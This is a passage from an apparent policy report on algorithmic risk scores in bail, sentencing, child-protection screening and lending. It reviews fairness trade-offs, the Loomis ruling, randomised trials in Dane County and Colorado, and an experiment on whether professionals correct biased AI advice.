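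An agency could equalise the false positive rates, but this would require a trade-off. If it kept the flags 60 percent reliable and flagged fewer people in group A until that group's false positive rate was also 17 percent, the system would miss about 74 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Chouldechova did a similar calculation for Broward County and found that COMPAS would have had to miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

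Alternatively, the agency could give up predictive parity. If the system wrongly flagged 280 people in group B instead of 120, both groups would have error rates of 40 percent. But only 39 percent of group B's flags would then be right. Another 160 people would be wrongly flagged and no one in group A would be better off, so equality between groups is not enough by itself.

One less wasteful way to relax predictive parity is to use a different cut-off for each group, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best course in some cases. In the Broward data, allowing flags to be slightly more reliable for one group than for the other made a wide range of error rates possible. With different cut-offs, however, two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

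The conflict disappears in two situations. If the base rates are equal, the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate. If prediction is perfect, there are no wrong flags and no missed reoffenders, so both error rates are zero in every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for probability scores. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means that among people given a 30 percent risk, about 30 percent in each group should reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend should too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A tool can nearly satisfy all three only if it is close to one of these exceptions. COMPAS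 is far from perfect prediction. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 62 percent of the time for each race.

### Choosing a measure

Both results hold whether a person or a computer does the sorting. Kleinberg and colleagues say that theirs applies equally to human decision-makers. A judge who detains some defendants as dangerous and releases others is also flagging people, and the base rates are the same whoever decides. If a non-automation default required both equal reliability and equal error rates, no imperfect risk score could pass where base rates differ. The default would then amount to a permanent ban on such scores, and the judges who replaced them would fail the same test.

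The arithmetic is therefore no reason to prefer either people or machines, because it does not show which makes fewer errors or leaves a smaller gap between groups. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and warns against abandoning them because of negative headlines. But a more accurate tool can still spread its errors unequally.

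Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and the answer depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, Broward's rates would give Black defendants who do not reoffend about two and a half more months on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. If flagged people instead received extra help, the harm would fall on those who were wrongly not flagged, and the false negative rate would matter more.

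Estimates of how bad each error is also differ widely. Chouldechova cites figures that make a missed reoffender between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, which would favour flagging many people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that supports flagging few. It asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

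A software company has no authority to decide which measure of fairness a risk score must meet. For a non-automation default to work, a legislature or another accountable public body should choose the measure before anyone tests the system. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever measure its product satisfies.

The data may not show whether COMPAS is fair, because ProPublica had to count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police in Broward County were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true reoffending rates of the two groups would be closer together than the recorded 51 and 39 percent. Buyl and De Bie conclude that nobody can measure the fairness of COMPAS without a true record of offending. A strict default to human decision would therefore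 keep the score out of court, but the distortion would remain, because a judge who decides without the score still reads the same arrest record.

### Whether fairness measures are the right test

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the argument over error rates misses the main issue. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he argues, it would still be unclear whether using COMPAS was just. Detaining people for crimes they have not committed, which he calls "precrime", may fail to treat them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score, and the tool may delay deeper reform. Narayanan does not take a side on precrime here, but he objects that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from such questions.

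His title refers to the mistake of treating fairness as a property of an algorithm when it belongs to the whole decision process. A score affects people through the officials who use it, and judges respond to scores in different ways. He accepts unequal error rates as a sign that the wider process may be discriminatory, but he would not require a system to have equal rates.

Passing a fairness test also doesn't show that a tool works. Narayanan says vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. Tossing a coin for each defendant would pass ProPublica's test, because the false positive and false negative rates would be 50 percent in every group, but it would be useless for predicting who will reoffend.

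This is a good reason for the standard in a non-automation default to cover more than error rates. An agency should also have to show that the tool predicts something relevant and that people can contest the result. Narayanan's objection is a weaker argument for having a person decide. A judge who detains someone on a hunch about future crimes is also practising precrime, and does so without a published error rate. Narayanan notes that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a traditional one, so the lack of a table like ProPublica's for a county's judges is not evidence that the judges are fairer.

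He also does not want officials to give up predictive tools. He thinks fairness requires, for now, that these tools support officials rather than replace them. This fits the narrow reading of the default, but under the broad reading the judge would not see an unproven score.

### A judge's decision under *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of COMPAS at sentencing in July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica's investigation appeared. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on the scales for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

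The report warned that scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

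Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the formula was secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and because the score judged him by the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account. The court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history listed in the report, such as the number of past arrests, and dispute the resulting scores. The sentence would still be individual as long as the score did not determine it. Using sex made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

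The first answer is only partly convincing, because knowing that the report correctly lists 12 arrests does not help a defendant find out whether the formula gives those arrests too much weight.

The court let judges use COMPAS for three purposes: diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. A score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether community supervision is safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should give five warnings:

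- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample. Wisconsin has not yet validated it on its own population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
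- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the scores, but they don't explain what to do with a particular one. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk of minority defendants can't tell whether an 8 should have been a 7 or a 4. The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. If a judge decides that a defendant cannot be supervised safely in the community, prison may be the only option left.

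The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can review them. But those reasons don't prove that the judge reached the decision independently, since someone who has already seen a high score can usually find other facts in the file that support it. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Bradley accepted that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That may be true, but no one can check it. A provisional sentence recorded before the judge sees the score would be better evidence.

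The burden of proof also fell on the defendant, who in Wisconsin has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor. The state could use COMPAS at sentencing before completing a validation study for its own population. The court responded to doubt about the tool by warning the judge. A non-automation default, on the broad reading, would have put the burden on the state and withheld the score until the state produced the study.

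### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, binding rules on these scores come largely from state laws and from rulings such as *Loomis*, and some of these rules promote the scores' use. According to Bradley, by 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk and needs assessment if the presentence report included one, and Pennsylvania had provided for a risk instrument to help determine sentences. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the decision as an endorsement of COMPAS in sentencing, although the court spent much of its opinion restricting that use.

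Narayanan says that by 2025 bias audits had become a ritual in many fields, while a meaningful chance to appeal remained much harder to get. He attributes this partly to cost, because explanations and appeals need staff, which automation is supposed to reduce. He also describes vendors who sell a tool by promising full automation and, once it makes mistakes, point to fine print that requires a person to make the final decision.

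Newer guidance focuses on the agencies that choose and use these tools. The AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, has drawn up a decision framework for users. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) shows how to apply it to different AI tools in three examples. The framework is not legally binding and the uses in the examples are hypothetical, so a court would still need to measure how often its own tool is wrong and for whom.

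## Judges and child-protection staff who decide with a score

A risk score's error rate does not show whether judges decide better with the score than without it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, treats these as separate questions. A score may predict reoffending fairly well but no better than judges do, and a score that predicts better than they do may have no effect because they disregard it.

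An agency that applies a non-automation default can compare three options: a person alone, a person with the score, and the score alone. Courts and child-protection agencies almost never decide by score alone, so researchers have to estimate how score-only decisions would perform.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

That estimate is difficult because of the selective-labels problem, in which the decision itself determines whether researchers can observe the outcome they need to check it. If a judge releases a defendant, researchers can find out whether she missed her court date or the police arrested her again, but if the judge jails her, nobody learns what she would have done.

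The simplest way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But judges also see things that the record leaves out. If they jail people who threaten a witness in the corridor, for example, the jailed group is more dangerous than its records suggest, and the assumption makes an algorithm that would have released some of them look better than it is.

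Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail in which Kleinberg and another group of colleagues reduced the problem. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they were not supposed to jail a low-risk defendant for another reason, such as punishment. Cases also reached judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others.

Suppose two judges have caseloads that are alike on average, but the lenient one releases 85 of every 100 defendants and the strict one releases 70. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 85 released defendants behaved, so they can have the algorithm choose 15 of them to jail. If fewer of the remaining 70 reoffend than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. Kleinberg and his colleagues had to try a range of assumptions about defendants who stay in jail whichever judge they get.

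In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the risk range rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

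The best evidence for letting a score decide alone concerns a machine-learning model that the researchers built for the purpose, and most scores in use are simpler. Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, and found that an algorithm would improve on the decisions where those mistakes occurred. Whether it should replace all the judges' decisions depended on how one values the different kinds of error.

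### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use in real cases. It is based on a person's age and criminal record, but not on race or sex. It rates the risk that the person will miss court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violent crime. A second formula uses these ratings, along with local policy and resources, to recommend either release without a deposit or cash bail.

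From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county showed the score and recommendation to the commissioner, the judicial officer in charge, in a randomly chosen half of first court hearings and withheld them in the other half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner did not see it.

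| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both favour release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favour cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Commissioner releases, algorithm recommends bail | 195 | 162 |
| Commissioner sets bail, algorithm recommends release | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 70% | 76% |

Decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when the commissioner had not seen it (left-hand column) and 76 percent when the commissioner had, so showing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. If an agency publishes only how often its staff agree with a tool, readers cannot tell how much the tool influences decisions and might mistake agreement for deference.

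To find out whether the score made decisions more accurate, the researchers again had to deal with selective labels. Suppose each half of the trial had 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *U* would stay out of trouble if released. If the commissioner released 600 of those *U* people without the score and 610 with it, then *U* − 600 people faced unnecessary bail in one half and *U* − 610 in the other. Random assignment makes *U* about the same in both halves, so the score prevented about ten unnecessary bail decisions, whatever *U* is. Researchers can count wrongful releases directly.

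In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or by race or sex. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for risky men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compared the algorithm with the commissioner using the cases where they disagreed, because the two make the same mistakes wherever they agree. The outcome is known in the 195 cases where the commissioner released someone against the recommendation. It is uncertain only in the 89 cases where the commissioner imposed bail against a recommendation to release, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results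 the algorithm could have had in them. Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail, especially on non-white arrestees. It showed no clear advantage in avoiding wrongful releases.

Part of the difference comes from the threshold at which the county's formula recommends bail. The algorithm recommended bail in about 36 percent of cases and the commissioner imposed it in about 25 percent, so a formula that recommended bail less often might have done better. The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. When the outcome was violent crime, the commissioner did better unless a wrongful release was more than about 2.9 times as bad as unnecessary bail. Some of the estimates that Chouldechova cites are higher than that, and at those values the data could not show whether the commissioner or the algorithm did better.

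Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the facts used to calculate the score, and it too recommended bail unnecessarily often. Far more capable models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. The score changed some decisions. Among people rated 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45 percent without a deposit when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. But a new crime followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

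Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where missed court dates rose only modestly with the rating. Or bail may have made little difference, since they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If bail made little difference, setting it differently could not have reduced crime much, even with a better score or a better commissioner, though more accurate decisions could still have spared people from paying bail unnecessarily.

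The county expanded its use of the score before these results were available. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, it planned to supply scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. A broad non-automation default would have required the county to wait for the results. The trial detected no harm from the score, but the county could not have known this when it expanded the score's use.

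### How judges depart from scores

Kentucky has required judges to consider a pretrial risk score since 2011. Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found that judges there changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. After allowing for different regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. In a brief with case studies of Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

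Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants. The study detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

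The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges' departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, while age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient treatment.

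Requiring Virginia's judges to obey the score might have slightly increased racial disparities, according to a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2019). The largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Youth raises a person's predicted risk, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy, so some overrides probably reflected a different view of punishment rather than a bad prediction. In the simulation, full obedience also meant fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Those figures are tentative because the simulation assumes that people in prison would reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score, and selective labels make that assumption doubtful.

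More recent figures from New York City show that judges often depart from a tool's recommendations. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which predicts whether people will return to court, recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of them, at similar rates for each racial and ethnic group. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that judges followed these recommendations in about half of non-violent felony cases and 30 percent of violent ones. In the violent cases, they released 43 percent of white defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants.

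Those gaps are a reason to examine the judges, but they do not prove that the judges discriminated. Violent felonies vary widely in seriousness, and the groups may have faced different charges. The judges may also have considered more than the tool measures.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research on courts shows no evidence that judges rely too heavily on scores. This weakens the automation-bias argument for the broad reading of the default, under which an agency would withhold an unproven score. It also means an agency cannot count on a good score to correct judges' decisions, since judges may ignore it most often for the defendants it would help.

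### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child-protection hotline staff face a similar choice with less time. When a teacher or neighbour reports a concern, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives staff a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on past records. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The county made investigation the default for the highest scores, and staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

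*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that the county had an ethical analysis done before it introduced the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. The tool still has a weakness that is hard to remove, because the authorities themselves decide which children enter foster care. If they have removed children from some groups too readily, the tool will learn to predict more removals in those groups, much as a score trained on arrests reflects police habits.

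*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff whose tool had displayed some miscalculated scores. Staff followed these scores less often than correct ones, even where an override needed approval, so they were not simply obeying the tool. The researchers take this as a warning against full automation, which would have acted on every error. But staff who follow wrong scores less often can still follow many of them.

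In the same county, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with those the score alone would have produced. They estimated that the score alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap was 9 points when staff decided. They repeated the analysis on updated county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), and the main result held.

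A smaller gap in investigation rates does not show that staff chose the right families, because they could investigate groups at equal rates and still miss the children in most danger. The comparison also leaves out staff working without a score, as they would again if human decision were the default. Judging that option requires cases that staff decided without the tool and an outcome that the agency did not produce itself.

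### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports and had capacity to investigate roughly 30 percent of the children. The teams could consult a score much like Allegheny's for a random half of households and saw no score for the rest. Consulting the score was voluntary, and staff recorded looking at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

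Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by later hospital visits, which neither the teams nor the tool's developers had seen. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 for other children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time. An index combining six kinds of visit linked to abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. That result was statistically clearer, but the researchers had specified only the index's components in advance, not the index itself.

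The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. The families they did not investigate had fewer later signs of harm than uninvestigated families in the control group, and the teams' investigations were more likely to find an injury.

The results on race are promising, but the trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also seemed to shrink by half or more, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported strong significance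 because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills corrected.

To assess the score alone, Grimon and Mills considered a hypothetical rule that would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They favoured the rule by assuming that skipping an investigation staff had carried out would have caused the child no extra harm. Under realistic assumptions about the benefits of an investigation, teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, though not by a clear margin. The rule would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did on their own, with no sign that this would have made their children safer.

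The trial covered one county with a population about 92 percent white, and it found no significant effect on repeat reports or on removals from home. It is still the strongest field evidence here that people can do better with a score than without one. This creates a difficulty for the broad reading of the default, which would bar anyone from showing staff an unproven score and so prevent the trials that might prove it. A workable rule would need an exception for controlled trials with a limited number of families and an end date.

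Some agencies have abandoned such tools instead, as Oregon did with its child-abuse algorithm in 2022. Grimon and Mills note that fears of built-in bias have held back adoption in other states. Withdrawing a tool leaves staff to decide without a score, and in Colorado the teams without one investigated low-risk Black children much more often.

### What made overrides useful

The Colorado score was based on a family's history and did not take into account the call that had just come in. A child with no record could therefore receive a low rating despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required to be investigated, while a child with a long record could receive a high rating even if the new complaint did not amount to abuse or neglect. Managers had taught staff about this gap with examples like these, and the team heard the caller's full account before anyone looked up the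 score.

The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. When they had it, they mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff effort piecing together old records, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Group discussion may also have helped, but the trial did not test individuals working alone.

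Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. A 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, examined 62 bail judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, details that the algorithm lacked. Less successful judges tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which the algorithm also lacked but which predicted little. Both groups could have given plausible reasons for their overrides.

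Requiring staff to write down why they departed from a score is a weak check unless someone later compares their reasons with what happened. For bail, this requires tracking released defendants and comparing judges who have similar caseloads. A court with two or three judges would struggle to collect enough cases to tell good judgment from luck.

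## An experiment on whether overseers correct biased advice

In a court or welfare office, researchers rarely know exactly how biased a score is, so they struggle to tell whether staff who depart from it are correcting its bias or adding their own. A team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, avoided this problem by building the advice systems themselves. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs and loans. One group received advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account, another from a system that ignored both, and a control group decided alone.

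### The tasks and the two advisers

The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, played two small games that stood in for a job and a loan. In the hiring task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and they averaged 61 correct sums. In the lending task, they learned that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300 and decided how much to give back to the lender. They could keep everything, but on average they returned 108 points.

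That summer, the professionals acted as employers or lenders. Recruiters earned four points for each correct sum by a person they had hired, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned what a borrower had repaid. The stakes were low, since 100 points were worth €4.30, but a good choice paid more than a bad one. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen listed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

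The advisers were machine-learning models trained on the 528 applicants' results. The discriminatory version, which the researchers call "generic", used all six facts, while the fair version left out gender and nationality. Both graded each fact, and the applicant overall, on a scale from double minus to double plus. The discriminatory adviser favoured men strongly and Germans mildly.

The researchers told participants that relying on the discriminatory adviser could lead them to discriminate, and asked questions to check that they had understood. The bias was also visible on the screen. In one sample pair, being male earned a double plus and being female a double minus, so participants who wanted to correct for gender could see which line to ignore.

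The "fair" model in this experiment was fair only in the sense that it did not use gender or nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried changing how much weight each past case carried in training, but this did not give satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they removed both from the model. A model without them can still make more errors about one group than another, because income or education may differ between the groups, so an agency that had only removed them would not have met a standard based on error rates. Removing them also lowered the share of correct predictions from about 92 to 85 percent for lending and by a similar amount for hiring.

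The researchers measured bias by estimating how each difference between two applicants changed the chance of being chosen. If gender made no difference, a woman paired with an otherwise similar man would be chosen half the time. In the control group, she was chosen about 54 percent of the time. Bankers showed no gender bias, so this preference came from the recruiters. The control group also favoured applicants of their own nationality. A rule that returned these decisions to people would therefore have given them to biased decision-makers.

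Asking the professionals about their preferences would not have revealed the gender bias. Before choosing, participants said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and 51 percent preferred men. In the control group, these stated gender preferences did not significantly predict whom participants chose.

### How far people followed the advice

Even when the adviser graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants followed the fair adviser no more often than the discriminatory one.

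Participants mostly disregarded both advisers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help. The advice still had a small influence, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers controlled for the facts participants could see. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary from the unit that ran the study, emphasises that people were equally likely to follow either adviser, which is correct but could give the impression that they deferred to both.

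Disregarding the advice cost participants money, as the average results show:

| | No adviser | Fair adviser | Discriminatory adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the adviser recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the workers people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the workers the adviser recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

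The control group did no better than random selection, and having an adviser did not improve the results. The discriminatory adviser made the most profitable recommendations, which gave participants a financial reason to tolerate its bias. Following the fair hiring adviser offered a much smaller benefit, since the workers it recommended completed only about one more sum than those people chose. Both advisers' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on.

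Participants' own accounts were a poor guide to what they did. They rated the two advisers as equally fair, despite learning that one of them used gender and nationality. Those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it. An agency that checks its human oversight by asking staff whether they understand a tool or how much they rely on it could get reassuring answers that bear little relation to what staff decide.

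### What happened to the bias

With the fair adviser, the preference for women shrank or disappeared. The adviser had less effect on bias by nationality. German participants still disfavoured Italian applicants, probably because advice that leaves nationality out gives people no reason to stop considering it.

The discriminatory adviser made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was largest among Italian participants, who had not disfavoured Italians when they decided alone. Here the human overseers did not correct the adviser's bias, and some adopted it.

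The effect on gender is less clear. In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the discriminatory adviser turned the preference for women into a bias against them. In the main analysis of the full report, the adviser reduced the preference for women and reversed it only among male participants. The adviser's grades for gender also had only a marginal effect on choices, so the full report's more cautious conclusion seems better supported.

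On that version, a biased adviser made the overall result more equal, although nobody had corrected its bias. This happened because the adviser favoured men and the recruiters favoured women, so the two biases partly cancelled out. In an office whose staff already favoured men, the same adviser would probably have widened the gap. An audit of the software could not reveal this difference between the offices, but the trials with staff that Green wants before adoption could.

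The researchers also tested whether accurate and unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely, a danger they take from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With perfect advice, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man. The gap then looks like 3, and she gets the job because of the employer's mistake.

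Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an adviser as without one. But the danger arises only if people use the advice to judge quality, and these participants barely used it. Staff who trusted an adviser more might still behave as Khan fears.

### Why people overrode the adviser

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who replayed part of the task while thinking aloud. All had volunteered, and they explained their reasoning months after the experiment, so the interviews suggest why they overrode the adviser but do not prove what caused the original choices.

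Many participants thought they could judge an individual case better than a machine. They looked at how facts fitted together, such as whether someone's income made sense for their age and education, and doubted that the adviser could do the same. The models could combine facts in complex ways, but the explanation on the screen hid this by grading each fact separately. The explanation may therefore have encouraged people to override the adviser in the mistaken belief that it could not combine facts. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people may themselves tend to add facts up one by one.

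Interviewees also wanted information that the task did not provide, such as a full CV or whether a borrower was married. They were happier to let software process data than guide a decision, and they were more cautious when a mistake would be expensive. One would probably have accepted the software's advice on a car loan but not on a mortgage.

Fairness was seldom the main reason to depart from the advice. Interviewees generally put their employer's interests first, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." This is a problem for any rule that relies on individual overseers to protect applicants. If the organisation benefits from a biased tool, an overseer who corrects it must act against the employer's apparent interests, with no instructions on when to do so. Interviewees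 asked for such instructions, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

### What the experiment leaves open about officials

Recruiters and bankers choose the applicant who will bring in the most money. A benefits officer applies legal rules and may have to justify a refusal to a court, so might take a warning about discrimination more seriously than they do. But the officer may also have a supervisor who expects agreement with the software, which would make the officer take the warning less seriously. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

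The experiment's design also removed the main advantage of staff in the Colorado child-protection trial, who knew things that the score left out. The recruiters and bankers saw only the facts that the discriminatory adviser used, so they had no independent evidence to help them catch a mistake about an individual. They could still have corrected the bias by ignoring two lines on the screen, so the result on nationality is harder to excuse than the failure to choose better workers.

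Before Green surveyed the policies that depend on human overseers, he and Chen tested how members of the public used risk scores to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and people seeking loans (Green and Chen 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract of Chen's talk on their joint work, reports that the scores made participants more biased and more averse to risk. In the pretrial task, seeing a score led people to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Participants' predictions were also less accurate than the score, even when they could see it.

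By contrast, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) found that members of the public did not anchor on a risk score, meaning that the score did not pull their predictions towards it. They spent less than ten seconds on most cases. The study also found that judges' decisions depended partly on matters unrelated to the chance of rearrest, whereas the participants' predictions did not. Quick predictions from short online descriptions may therefore be a poor guide to how judges use a score.

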